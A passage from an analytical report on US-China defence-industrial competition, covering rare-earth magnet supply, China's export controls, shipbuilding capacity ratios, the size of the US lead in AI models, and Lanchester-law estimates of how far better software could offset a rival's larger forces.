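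Motors are probably the tightest constraint because they also need magnets, although the tonnage is very small. If each motor contains 5 g of magnets, building 10 million four-motor drones a year would take 200 tonnes annually. The 340,000 drones in the Pentagon's Drone Dominance plan would need about 7 tonnes, which even a small American magnet plant could supply. The main thing the United States lacks is factories that can cut such tiny magnets and wind millions of motors at a low price.

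### China's export controls

China tripled the number of mineral tariff codes that require an export licence between 2023 and April 2025, according to Altiorem's *Global critical minerals outlook series*. The table lists the controls that matter most for weapons and their status at the start of December 2026. "Dual-use" goods have both civilian and military uses.

| In force from | Control | Position in December 2026 |
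|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
| September 2023 | Licences for some drone engines, sensors and radios; revised in September 2024 | In force |
| September 2024 | Licences for antimony | In force |
| December 2024 | General ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| December 2024 | Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |
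| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, including samarium, dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| Announced October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, for some foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, and for some battery materials | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

After a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump, China suspended the October 2025 controls for a year. On 9 November 2026, it extended the suspension by only two months while trade talks continued, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. Two weeks later, it also extended the suspension of its general ban on gallium, germanium and antimony by two months.

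The suspensions do little for weapons makers. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban on exports to American military users is still in force. An American phone company can apply to buy Chinese gallium, but a radar manufacturer that wants it for the Pentagon can't. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), the April 2025 controls still apply to the heavy rare earths in missile magnets, and exporters generally need a licence for each sale. The US Geological Survey, USGS (2026), reports that China has begun giving selected exporters general licences, which make repeat sales easier.

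Prices are the clearest measure of the effect. In its 2026 outlook, the IEA found that gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost around five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. The price of tungsten, used in armour-piercing ammunition and cutting tools, had risen sixfold. Delays are harder to measure because arms companies rarely publish how many weapons are waiting for one part.

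The controls have disrupted individual drone makers much more than total drone output. After China imposed sanctions on the American drone maker Skydio in October 2024, the company lost its battery supplier and limited customers to one battery per drone. In May 2025 Zelensky complained that China was selling Mavic camera drones to Russia but not to Ukraine, which China denied. Yet deliveries of FPV drones to Ukraine's army kept growing fast in 2025. Motors and circuit boards are small, cheap and easy to resell through a third country, so licences are hard to enforce. If China seriously tried to stop this trade, it could do far more damage.

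### The Pentagon's agreement with MP Materials

MP Materials owns the rare-earth mine at Mountain Pass in California, the second largest in the world, and a refinery beside it. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the company's largest shareholder, investing $400 million for a stake that could reach 15%. MP Materials (2025) announced that the money would help it build a large magnet plant called 10X. The Pentagon also lent the company $150 million for separating heavy rare earths, and two banks offered $1 billion for the plant.

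The Pentagon also guaranteed MP a minimum of $110 per kilogram of NdPr for ten years, when the price in China was about $63, according to the price-reporting agency Argus. It guaranteed buyers for everything that 10X makes in its first ten years. The Payne Institute's *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* puts this commitment at 7,000 tonnes of magnets a year.

The next table compares MP's plans with its position in early November 2026, as described by Griffin (2026) in *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*.

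| | Plan in 2025 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rare earths | Start commissioning in mid-2026 | First equipment running; commercial output of dysprosium and terbium due by the end of the year |
| Magnets from the first plant, in Texas | First commercial output by the end of 2025 | Customer tests passed; first sales to General Motors due by the end of the year |
| Magnets from 10X | Start commissioning in 2028, for a company total of 10,000 tonnes a year | Under construction; commissioning due in late 2028 |

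Refining has gone well. MP produced 1,018 tonnes of NdPr oxide in the third quarter of 2026, up from 721 tonnes a year earlier. At that rate it makes about 4,070 tonnes a year. About 86% of the oxide's weight is metal, and magnets are roughly 30% rare earths, so the yearly magnet output that this could support is:

4,070 × 0.86 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 11,700 tonnes

MP Materials already refines roughly enough neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr) for the 10,000 tonnes of magnets it plans to make from 2028, although some material is lost in manufacturing. By early November it had not sold any finished magnets from Texas. In the first quarter, all $21.1 million of its magnet division's revenue came from materials for making magnets (MP Materials, 2026).

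The Texas plant is about a year late. In November 2025 MP's chief executive, James Litinsky, still expected commercial output by the end of that year, TipRanks reported. The plant may have made some magnets by then, but General Motors also had to approve them. Sales will probably stay small until the second half of 2027 because customers will use up their existing magnets first. A missile maker would have to run its own tests, since passing a car maker's tests doesn't qualify a magnet for a missile.

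For missiles, the samarium date may be more worrying. MP expects to start producing samarium in the first half of 2028, three years after China's licence requirement began.

### How long does new supply take?

A new mine typically takes more than 15 years from discovery to first production. Exploration and permits take up much of that time, so a government in a hurry could shorten it. Perpetua Resources spent about eight years getting federal approval before it could start building a mine in Idaho for gold and antimony, which is used in the primers that set off ammunition.

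Refineries and magnet plants are quicker to build, but still too slow for a short war. MP expects to produce heavy rare earths about a year and a half after the July 2025 agreement, but it was adding equipment to a working refinery and had received its first Pentagon award for this work in early 2022. It expects the first sales from its Texas magnet plant about four and a half years after construction began. It plans to commission 10X nearly three years after breaking ground.

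Construction times for explosives plants vary more. In November 2024 the US Army signed a $435 million contract for a TNT plant in Kentucky, with production planned for about 2028. The builder is Repkon USA, an affiliate of the Turkish firm whose machinery General Dynamics is replacing at Mesquite. Construction can be faster in an emergency. In May 1988 an explosion destroyed one of the two American plants that made ammonium perchlorate, and its owner had a replacement running in Utah little more than a year later. The owner already knew the process, had customers waiting and could build on open land. A company making TNT for the first time would probably take longer.

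AI could speed up the planning of these plants, as with other factories. It might also help operators keep the long series of tanks in a rare-earth refinery in balance. MP's chief operating officer, Michael Rosenthal, warned that the effects of a minor disruption can last several weeks. Better control would probably prevent some disruptions, but the liquid would still take time to pass through the tanks after a mistake.

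### Stockpiles and other remedies

A stockpile is the only remedy that works on the first day. How long it lasts depends on how much supply is left:

T = S ÷ (D − s)

Here S is the stock, D is yearly use and s is the yearly supply that still arrives. If weapons makers use 100 tonnes of magnets a year, can still buy 40 and have 180 in storage, they can keep working for three years. MP expects to take about that long to build 10X.

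Magnets are also cheap to stockpile. If a missile contains $200 worth of them, a four-year supply for a line making 1,000 missiles a year costs $800,000, less than the price of many single missiles. Early in 2026 the United States announced a minerals stockpile called Project Vault, which USGS (2026) describes as focused on rare earths, lithium, nickel and similar metals. Rare-earth oxide is little use without a factory to turn it into magnets. Finished magnets would be more useful for missiles already in production, but a new AI-generated design might need a different shape, so it would make sense to store both oxide and magnets. Some energetics age in storage (nitrocellulose slowly decomposes), so an army has to test and replace them.

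Recycling can add to the supply of rare earths, but much less than a mine can. In September 2026 the Canadian company Cyclic Materials opened the largest American rare-earth recycling plant, in Arizona (Arnoldi, 2026, *Cyclic Materials starts commercial operation of rare earths recovery facility in Arizona*). It can process 25,000 tonnes of old components a year. If magnets make up 5% of that weight, they contain about 375 tonnes of rare earths, roughly what MP produces in a month. The supply also depends on how many old motors people throw away, which a government can't easily increase in a war.

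Allies are a more promising source. The Australian company Lynas began producing dysprosium and terbium oxides in Malaysia in 2025, and Poland already supplies most American TNT. But allies preparing for the same war want these materials too. Private investors are also wary, because China could lift its controls and undercut a new plant. BOFIT notes that global investment in critical minerals fell by 9% in 2025 despite the shortages. Industrial Info Resources' *Slow Market for U.S. Rare-Earth Magnets Sends Players Abroad* counts more than $5.8 billion of active and proposed American magnet projects, but its headline suggests that orders aren't keeping up.

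This is a good argument for the Pentagon's price guarantee, which costs less as the market recovers. At MP's current output, the guarantee would cost about $190 million a year with the July 2025 price gap of $47 per kilogram. MP now expects to sell its NdPr for about $100 per kilogram and receive roughly $8 per kilogram in support, or about $33 million a year. A second company, USA Rare Earth, sold its first magnets from an Oklahoma plant in September and aims for capacity of 1,200 tonnes a year in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *USA Rare Earth Targets Stillwater Line 1b Addition for Q2 2027* (2026).

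Substitution works best when engineers plan it before a shortage. The US Army qualified the explosive IMX-101 in 2010 to replace TNT in artillery shells, mainly because it is less likely to explode by accident. It also gives the Army another way to fill shells, although it needs its own special ingredients. A drone maker could use ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, if it accepted a heavier motor and a shorter range. A missile has much less room for a bigger fin motor, and any change would require new tests.

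AI might improve this considerably. In 2024 the British company Materials Nexus announced a magnet without rare earths, designed with AI. Its partners made and tested the material within three months, far faster than usual. They still had to show that a factory could produce it by the tonne and that it would keep its strength for years in a hot motor. Perhaps AI would be more useful for designing weapons that don't need new materials. For example, an AI system given data on which materials are scarce could design a missile around parts that several suppliers already make.

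### How can a 1% industry stop a production line?

Binder is right about cost. If an input makes up a share *a* of a product's cost and the input's price is multiplied by *k*, the product's cost rises by the fraction *a* × (*k* − 1). A fivefold rise in the price of the magnets in a $1 million missile, from $200 to $1,000, raises the missile's cost by only 0.08%, which is too little for any government to cancel it.

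If a manufacturer can get only half the magnets it needs, it can finish only half the missiles, however cheap the magnets are. Paying more won't relieve the shortage until somebody builds another plant, qualifies a substitute or persuades another buyer to give up its supply.

In Binder's model, every industry grows together, so in effect the missing plant already exists or arrives on schedule. Building it wouldn't strain the economy, since the $1 billion of bank finance for 10X is less than 2% of the maximum value of the PAC-3 MSE contract. But 10X won't start commissioning until late 2028, three and a half years after China's April 2025 controls. That delay is longer than the lead Aschenbrenner thinks could decide a military rivalry.

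Robots would need magnets as well as precision reducers. If each humanoid contained 3 kg of magnets, making 10 million humanoids a year would take 30,000 tonnes, three times MP's planned capacity. China already makes several times 30,000 tonnes a year.

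## How large is China's lead in manufacturing and shipbuilding?

The size of China's industrial lead depends heavily on what one counts. The American and Chinese economies were roughly equal in total output in early 2024, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *United States Must Improve Its Shipbuilding Capacity*. But total output is a poor guide to military production because it includes hospitals and law firms as well as steel mills. China's lead in particular goods, such as magnets and battery cells, is far larger than a comparison of total output would suggest.

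China's lead in shipbuilding is enormous, and ships would matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan. China has 46.59% of the world shipbuilding market and the United States has 0.13%, a ratio of about 360 to 1, according to the Naval Institute article. China's largest state-owned shipbuilder completed more commercial tonnage in 2024 than the whole American industry had since the Second World War, according to CSIS's *China Dominates the Shipbuilding Industry*. China also has far more merchant ships to supply a long war. Fewer than 100 American-flagged ships trade internationally, while China has an estimated fleet of more than 5,500, according to a letter from 119 members of Congress reported in *More Than 100 Lawmakers Push to Include SHIPS for America Act* (Schuler, 2026).

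### The 232-to-1 estimate

The most widely repeated figure is that China has 232 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States. It comes from a single briefing slide by the US Office of Naval Intelligence (ONI), which began circulating online in July 2023. The Navy confirmed that the slide was genuine, as Trevithick (2023), in *Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China’s 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity*, reported. ONI put the capacity of Chinese yards at about 23.25 million gross tons and that of American yards at less than 100,000:

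23,250,000 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 232

Since the American figure is only an upper limit, the ratio could be higher, and the last two digits mean very little.

Gross tonnage measures a ship's enclosed volume, not its weight. The largest container ships each measure more than 200,000 gross tons, so a yard that finished one in a year would have built more than twice the entire American capacity shown on the slide. A destroyer is much smaller, but builders have to fill it with engines, cables, sensors and weapons. The 232-to-1 ratio therefore mostly compares how much cargo space the two countries can build.

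A Navy spokesperson told TWZ that ONI had used public sources, including commercial shipbuilding data, and had revised the slide over time. The slide was meant to give context rather than a detailed study of China's commercial industry. Trevithick couldn't tell how much the American figure accounted for commercial yards. The slide also attributes more than 70% of China's shipbuilding revenue to naval work. Even though warships cost far more per ton than merchant ships, that share is hard to believe because China has nearly half the world's merchant shipbuilding market.

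The estimate is still a fairly good rough description of the commercial gap. In 2023, ONI estimated that China had about 40% of the commercial market. In April 2025, the White House's *Restoring America's Maritime Dominance* put China's share at about half and the United States' share still below 1%.

### From tonnage to warships

The gap is much smaller for warships. "Battle force" in the table means combat ships, submarines, mine warfare ships, large amphibious ships and large support ships.

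| Measure | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world shipbuilding market, early 2024 | 46.59% | 0.13% | about 360 |
| Shipbuilding capacity in gross tons, 2023 slide | 23.25 million | under 100,000 | over 232 |
| Warships in service that were launched after 2010 | about 250 | about 75 | about 3.3 |
| Battle force, 2020 | 355 | 296 | 1.2 |
| Battle force, 2035 (projected in 2023) | 475 | 305–317 | 1.5 |

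The third row is an estimate. CSIS's *Unpacking China's Naval Buildup* found that about 70% of China's warships were launched after 2010, compared with about 25% of the US Navy's, and the table applies those shares to the 2020 battle forces. The estimate leaves out ships that either navy has already retired.

Of these ratios, 3.3 is probably the best guide to how fast China has recently been adding warships compared with the United States. Fleet size reflects decades of past production, so the US total still includes ships built in the 1990s. The capacity figures include yards that have never built a warship. But the 3.3 ratio reflects peacetime choices. China could move more of its docks and workers to naval work, while the United States has very little commercial capacity to move.

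Ship counts can also mislead, because a Ticonderoga-class cruiser with 122 missile launch cells and a 1,500-ton Chinese Type 056 corvette each count as one ship. When China transferred 22 of those corvettes to its coast guard in 2021, the official size of its navy fell. The corvettes were about 6% of the navy's ships but surely a much smaller share of its tonnage and missiles.

Launch cells are a better measure of how many missiles a fleet can fire before it has to reload. They leave out a carrier's aircraft and a submarine's torpedoes, and Admiral Mike Gilday, then head of the US Navy, warned in 2022 against judging the fleet by its launch cells alone. Cells also add no firepower without missiles to fill them. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included only 57 Tomahawks, and at that rate it would take more than two years to buy enough to fill one cruiser.

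### Adding Japan and South Korea

No other change to the comparison matters as much as adding allies. The Naval Institute article gives South Korea 29.24% of the world market and Japan 17.25%. Together with the United States, that makes:

29.24 + 17.25 + 0.13 = 46.62%

This is almost exactly China's share, so a ratio of 360 to 1 becomes a ratio of 1 to 1. (The lawmakers' more recent figures, which give the three Asian countries more than 90% of world tonnage between them, fit this picture but don't separate them.)

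The US Navy can't simply use all that capacity, though. American law generally prohibits building the armed forces' ships in foreign yards unless the president grants a waiver. South Korea and Japan would also have to agree to help, and both are close enough to China that a war could damage their yards.

Ship repair is the easiest form of help to arrange. The supply ship USNS Wally Schirra has already spent seven months in a South Korean yard, according to The Maritime Executive's *What America Must Change to Make Korean Shipbuilding Matter*. South Korean firms are also investing in American yards, but those investments will take years to produce much.

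### How merchant shipbuilding helps a navy

A navy can use a merchant yard's welders, pipefitters and electricians, its docks and heavy cranes, and its many suppliers of engines and pumps. In China the same yards often build both merchant and naval ships, and the state-owned China State Shipbuilding Corporation does most naval construction. CSIS found that foreign companies, many from countries allied with the United States, buy 75% of the ships built at China's dual-use yards. These orders help keep workers and suppliers busy when the navy isn't ordering much.

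China's docks would be valuable too. ONI counted more than 50 that could physically hold an aircraft carrier. The United States has 66 shipyards, including eight that are actively building ships and 22 repair yards with dry docks, according to the White House. In November 2022, 18 of the US Navy's 50 attack submarines (36%) were in maintenance or waiting for it, against a target of no more than 20%.

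In a war that lasted a year or two, repair would matter more than new construction. Even a large commercial ship takes about four years from contract to delivery, but a yard might return a damaged destroyer to service in months. GAO warned in 2021 that the US Navy hadn't had to repair several battle-damaged ships in quick succession since the Second World War, and had given up much of its capacity to do so.

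Commercial experience helps most with ships that resemble merchant ships. General Dynamics NASSCO, a Californian yard, based the US Navy's Lewis B. Puller-class floating bases on an oil tanker it already built. Submarines need reactors and specialised plants that no merchant yard has, and a destroyer needs radars and missile launchers that the yard doesn't make. If a country can launch 40 destroyer hulls a year, but can make combat systems for only 12 and train crews for only 15, it will add 12 destroyers a year, even if it doubles the number of hulls.

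Moving to government work can be difficult for a shipyard. When the US Coast Guard hired Eastern Shipbuilding Group to build its Offshore Patrol Cutter, Eastern had never worked for the federal government or built such a complex ship. Work began before the design was stable, and the first cutter fell more than five years behind. The Coast Guard terminated the contract for two of the first four ships, and Eastern stopped work on the other two in November 2025. A yard that had built only cargo ships would presumably struggle with a destroyer even more than Eastern did with a patrol ship.

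Experts disagree about how closely naval and commercial shipbuilding should work together. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) recommend that American naval and commercial yards share supply chains. Kunkel (2026), in *The Markets Impacting the Revival of US Naval & Commercial Shipbuilding*, wants to separate the two industries completely and argues that the successful Asian yards already do this. Kunkel runs a marine technology company that has asked the government to support a commercial ship project. ONI describes Chinese yards that mix military and commercial work, which suggests that China, at least, has done well without separating them.

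### Why American warships are late

The following table lists the delays GAO found among ships under construction in February 2026. Oakley (2026) presented them to the House in April in *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding*.

| Ships | Expected delay in months |
|---|---|
| Last Zumwalt-class destroyer | 110 |
| Newest Arleigh Burke-class destroyers | 22–58 |
| Ford-class aircraft carriers | 12–57 |
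| Virginia-class attack submarines | 34–47 |
| America-class amphibious ships | 21–42 |
| San Antonio-class amphibious ships | 17–26 |
| First Columbia-class missile submarine | 18 |
| John Lewis-class oilers | 4–13 |

The oilers, which carry fuel for other ships and are the most like merchant ships of any on the list, have some of the shortest delays. The destroyers' delays are getting worse; a year earlier, they ranged from 8 to 33 months. The Navy wants two Virginia-class submarines a year, but in June 2025 builders were producing them at a rate of one a year.

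US Navy ships commonly take more than a decade to reach the fleet. Commercial builders are faster partly because they finish a design before they start construction, reuse parts of older designs and drop features that threaten the schedule. The functional design of the Constellation-class frigates, most of which the Navy cancelled in 2025, was only 87% complete more than three years after construction began.

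The yards have problems that a finished design wouldn't fix. GAO concluded in February 2025 that none of the seven companies building the Navy's main ships was in a position to meet its delivery goals, despite nearly $6 billion of government investment. The yards are short of space, and much of their equipment is old or specialised for one kind of ship. Experienced workers are retiring, and new ones need close supervision to avoid mistakes that require rework.

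Low wages are an important cause of the labour shortage. Representatives of one submarine builder told GAO that higher pay had already helped them recruit and keep workers. But a Coast Guard shipbuilder lost several workers in two weeks after a nearby yard raised wages with the Navy's help. Higher pay can move welders between yards quickly, but training more of them takes much longer.

The Pentagon has spent more than $10 billion since 2018 on expanding the companies that build submarines and their parts. Navy officials told GAO that they will need significantly more, but couldn't say how much. GAO examined 15 of the largest projects, three from each of the programme's five priorities, and found records that tracked results over time for only three of the 15. One priority is manufacturing technology, including AI, automation and 3D printing, but with so few records it is hard to tell whether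 these tools have sped up submarine construction.

### The Maritime Action Plan so far

In February 2026 the White House published America's Maritime Action Plan, which is meant to revive naval and commercial shipbuilding. It adopts GAO's long-standing advice to finish designs before awarding construction contracts. The Navy treats the plan as its strategy for the shipbuilding industry, but Oakley pointed out that it doesn't estimate the cost or specify who is responsible for what.

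The plan had produced few visible results by late 2026:

- Legislation: the SHIPS for America Act, which would fund and reorganise much of the industry, hadn't passed by the end of October. The House had put parts of it in its annual defence bill. That bill left out special economic zones for maritime companies, as Murray (2026), in *National Defense Bill Lacks Maritime Prosperity Zones*, reported.
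- Port fees: the government expected fees on Chinese-built ships to raise $3.2 billion for shipyards. After China retaliated, the two countries paused their fees until 10 November 2026, according to The Waterways Journal's *White House Releases Long Awaited Maritime Action Plan* (2026).
- Small yards: in August the government gave $35.1 million to 45 small shipyards, according to MarineLink's *MARAD Invests $35.1m Into Small US Shipyards* (2026). That is an average of $780,000 each, enough for a crane or some welding machines. Senators have proposed a record $110 million for 2027, according to The Waterways Journal's *Senate Panel Eyes Small Shipyard Funding* (2026).

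The White House has requested much more for the Navy's own ships, $65.8 billion for 2027. It removed Navy Secretary John Phelan in the spring, in large part because of frustration over slow shipbuilding, according to *FY 2027 Shipbuilding Plan Provides Stark Assessment, but Questions Remain* (Reisener, 2026).

The White House's August memorandum, *Rebuilding the United States Navy and America's Shipbuilding Industrial Base* (2026), would let foreign companies build the first two ships of up to three classes in their own yards. In return, each company would have to build or buy an American shipyard, train American workers, share its methods and build the rest of the ships in the United States. The candidates are an escort warship, a tanker and a vehicle carrier. The memorandum also bars the Navy from changing a proven foreign design without the Secretary of War's approval. Aircraft manufacturers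 wanted a similar design freeze in 1940.

Building US Navy ships in allied shipyards would be the quickest way to use allied capacity, but Congress may block it. *Congress seeks to limit US Navy vessels built in foreign shipyards* (Barrett, 2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to remove the president's power to approve foreign construction.

Korean companies are bringing their methods to the United States as part of a $150 billion commitment by South Korea. Hanwha bought a Philadelphia shipyard for $100 million in 2024 and announced a $5 billion infrastructure plan in 2025. HD Hyundai, one of the world's largest shipbuilders, plans a new yard on the Gulf coast with the American construction firm Kiewit. They intend to use robotic welding, automated production and digital twins, according to *HD Hyundai–Kiewit Shipyard Plan Signals New Phase in South Korea’s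 U.S. Shipbuilding* (Schuler, 2026).

HD Hyundai and Kiewit aim to start construction in 2027 and reach full operation by 2029. At first, the yard would build commercial ships, naval support ships and prefabricated sections for other yards. Those sections may be its most useful early product, because a crowded naval yard could launch more ships if another yard built part of each hull. But nobody has measured how much the automation would save in an American yard, and the warships would still need combat systems and trained crews.

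### How much do China's weaknesses offset its lead?

Chinese shipyards rely on foreign buyers. If the United States and its allies stopped ordering ships during a war, the yards would lose revenue and access to some foreign technology, but they would have more docks and workers available for naval work. Warship output could therefore rise or fall in the first few years.

Location is a more serious problem, because a shipyard has to be on the water and is too large to hide or move. In 2023 Carlos Del Toro, then the US Navy secretary, told Congress that China had 13 shipyards, at least one of which had more capacity than all American yards combined. Concentrating so much work in a few places is efficient, but it gives an enemy far fewer targets to hit than Ukraine's scattered drone workshops do. American yards are also an ocean away from China. But an American president might hesitate to bomb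 the mainland of a nuclear-armed country, and damaged yards can be rebuilt.

The quality of Chinese ships is harder to judge. CSIS cautions that newer ships aren't necessarily better, though ONI judged in 2020 that Chinese ships were increasingly comparable to American ones. GAO publishes the faults of American programmes in detail, and China has no equivalent public auditor. Corrupt purchasing, bad welds or unreliable weapons could therefore stay hidden from outsiders until a war. This difference in disclosure probably makes China's shipbuilders look better, relative to America's, than they are.

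Chinese warships would have to be much worse than American ones to cancel China's lead in recent warships. Even if each Chinese warship launched after 2010 were worth only half an American one, because it was smaller or less reliable, China would have added the equivalent of about 125 American warships while the United States added 75.

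## Can a lead in AI software offset a rival's larger industrial base?

Many Americans hope that a *software lead* can offset any advantage China has in building ships, drones and robots. A software lead is an advantage in AI capability that a country can copy to existing computers and weapons without building new hardware. Better software could make a country's existing weapons more effective, make new ones cheaper, or make its industry grow faster until it catches up with its rival's. A software update might reach a drone in days, while catching up industrially takes years, so how much a lead can offset depends heavily on how long it lasts.

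### How far ahead are American AI models?

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, when it was the most capable Chinese model the centre had evaluated. CAISI estimated that it performed about as well as an American model released eight months earlier (CAISI 2026). The gap looked more like two months on the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself had chosen.

The choice of test matters because many tests are now so easy that the best models get similar scores. On a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private CAISI test that involved rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The choice of test may explain why China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of only about 3% in October.

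Most other estimates put Chinese models three to eight months behind American ones. DeepSeek's own technical paper puts the gap at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, which also warns that the gap may be widening because American companies use AI to develop their next models. Mozilla's estimate for models that anyone can download is four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a Chinese model released in June matched an American one from the previous December, though it was only four months behind in hacking skills.

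In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the top American models in one kind of coding test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as the end of the American advantage. But a joint British and American government test found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at hacking, which is closer to military use than the coding test is (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

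Chinese developers keep up partly through distillation, training a model on another model's answers. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) pointed out that this could undercut American limits on chip sales. The US government and American AI companies are now trying to stop distillation, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases but expects to need 12 or more if it loses all access to computers abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that the gap with American models could grow to as much as nine months.

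These comparisons mostly cover released models, and American companies have held back some of their strongest ones, so the real lead may be longer. It still looks shorter than the one to three years that Aschenbrenner thinks could be decisive.

### Invention and adoption

The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2026) doubts that the United States can use drones and AI to offset a rival's larger forces, as it did against the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons early in the Cold War and later with stealth and guided weapons. His reason is that commercial companies develop both drones and AI, and the technology spreads within months. He calls the present position "essentially technological parity" and expects other armies to have equivalent AI tools before the US military has properly learned to use its own.

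Scharre thinks adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier but gave control of naval aviation to the air force, and fell behind Japan and the United States before the Second World War. He also cites Stephen Biddle, a scholar of warfare, who found that the opponents in land wars between 1956 and 1992 were on average less than three years apart in military technology. Something other than a technological lead must have decided most of those wars. More recently, by Scharre's account, Replicator produced only hundreds of drones instead of thousands.

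This seems right for general-purpose AI models. It's less convincing for software that an army trains on recordings from its own radars and weapons, because a rival can't distil such software from a public chatbot. Scharre also thinks computing power could give the United States a more lasting advantage. If both sides have equally good models, the side with more chips can run more copies of them, so he wants tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them. He hopes that these and other restrictions could extend a three-month lead to 18 months.

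### Lanchester's laws

How much better would the smaller side's weapons have to be? In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a way to calculate this. Suppose A units fight B units, every unit can aim at any enemy, and each one picks a new target when it destroys the last. The losses on each side then depend on how many enemies are shooting:

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Here a is the number of enemies that each A unit destroys per day, and b is the same for each B unit. It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant during the battle, so the two sides are evenly matched when:

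aA² = bB²

Under the *square law*, a side outnumbered three to one needs units nine times as effective to fight on even terms. This is because the larger side has more shooters and also divides the enemy's fire among more targets.

The *linear law* applies when units fire blindly into an area or fight one-on-one. Each side's losses then depend on both A and B, and the sides are evenly matched when aA = bB. A side outnumbered three to one needs units only three times as effective.

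Suppose 100 drones fight 300, and each of the 100 is four times as effective as each of the 300. Under the square law, the larger force destroys all 100 and has about 224 drones left. Under the linear law, the smaller force wins with 25 left.

Real battles don't fit either law well. The best-known success came in 1954, when the American analyst J. H. Engel fitted the square law to the battle of Iwo Jima, where about 73,000 Americans landed against 21,500 Japanese. In his fit, each Japanese defender was about five times as effective as each attacker, but would have had to be more than 11 times as effective for Japan to win. The curve followed American strength closely, but Engel had no daily figures for Japanese strength and chose the two effectiveness values to match the outcome. In 2004, Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes tried the laws on daily records from Kursk and the Ardennes. None fitted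 particularly well, and none was consistently better than the others. Effectiveness changes from day to day with terrain, surprise and supplies, and commanders often retreat long before they lose everything.

The figure of nine is therefore a rough indication of how much numbers can matter. Large differences in effectiveness are possible. In the Gulf War, the coalition destroyed nearly 100 Iraqi tanks for each one it lost, but this was due to better hardware and training as well as software.

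### How much can software improve an existing weapon?

Software can help a weapon survive as well as hit its target. If an update tripled a drone's hits and also cut the enemy's hits on it by two-thirds, the drone would be nine times as effective in Lanchester's sense.

How much better software can help depends on how badly the weapon performs now. Ukraine's interceptor drones succeed in more than 60% of their missions, so even perfect software would make them less than 1.7 times as successful. Software could improve a drone much more if jamming usually defeats it. Many Ukrainian drones can already fly the last several hundred metres by themselves if they lose the radio link. If such software raised a drone's success rate from 10% to 50%, an army would get five times as many hits from the same production.

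How much more effective American ships would need to be depends on how many of them reach the battle. China had 1.2 times as many battle-force ships as the United States in 2020, so under the square law, each American ship would need to be 1.44 times as effective as a Chinese one. Better software might provide that gain. But the US Navy operates all over the world. If only half its ships could reach Taiwan in time, China would have a 2.4-to-1 advantage there, and each American ship would need to be nearly six times as effective.

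Software can help a country waste fewer missiles, but it can't supply missiles the country doesn't have. Scharre estimates that by June 2026 the United States had used about half of its Patriot missiles and 50% to 80% of its THAAD interceptors against Iran. If better tracking let crews fire one interceptor at each target instead of two, the remaining stock would last twice as long. The first deliveries from new orders would take 25 to 51 months.

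A software lead helps most when it improves existing forces, because the effect is immediate. The lead lasts only until the rival has similar software, which improves its larger force as well and restores the full advantage of its numbers. A lead of eight months could help a great deal in a war that starts and ends within those months.

### Could AI make interceptors cheaper than missiles?

Missile attackers usually have an advantage over defenders, because missiles tend to be cheaper than the interceptors that stop them. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that AI could reverse this by the mid-2030s. His argument rests on the *cost-exchange ratio*, the amount one side must spend to neutralise each dollar the other side spends on weapons.

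In his example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so building more interceptors is a losing strategy. If AI did most of the design, testing paperwork and management, the leader's interceptor might cost only $100,000. The rival's missile would still cost $1 million because the rival would lack equally good AI. The leader could then afford to stop every new missile the rival built.

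Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten, but his example requires a factor of 100. A tenfold cut would lower the interceptor's cost from $10 million to $1 million, which only matches the cost of the missile. The figures are illustrative, but they show that the outcome depends heavily on the initial ratio of interceptor cost to missile cost.

His evidence for the cost reduction comes from two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development accounts for 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales for another 21% or 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% is the cost of making and launching what they sell. If AI reduces a share *s* of the cost by a factor *k*, the new cost as a fraction of the old is:

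(1 − s) + s/k

If AI made all the research and administration free, *s* would be between 0.49 and 0.69, and the total cost would fall by a factor of 2 to 3.2. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to cut the remaining costs by two-thirds to four-fifths.

Some of that may be possible without robots. The remaining costs include engineers' salaries and purchased parts that are expensive mainly because of design and testing. Pimpale's example is the star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation. It can cost over $100,000, though its physical components may cost only a few thousand.

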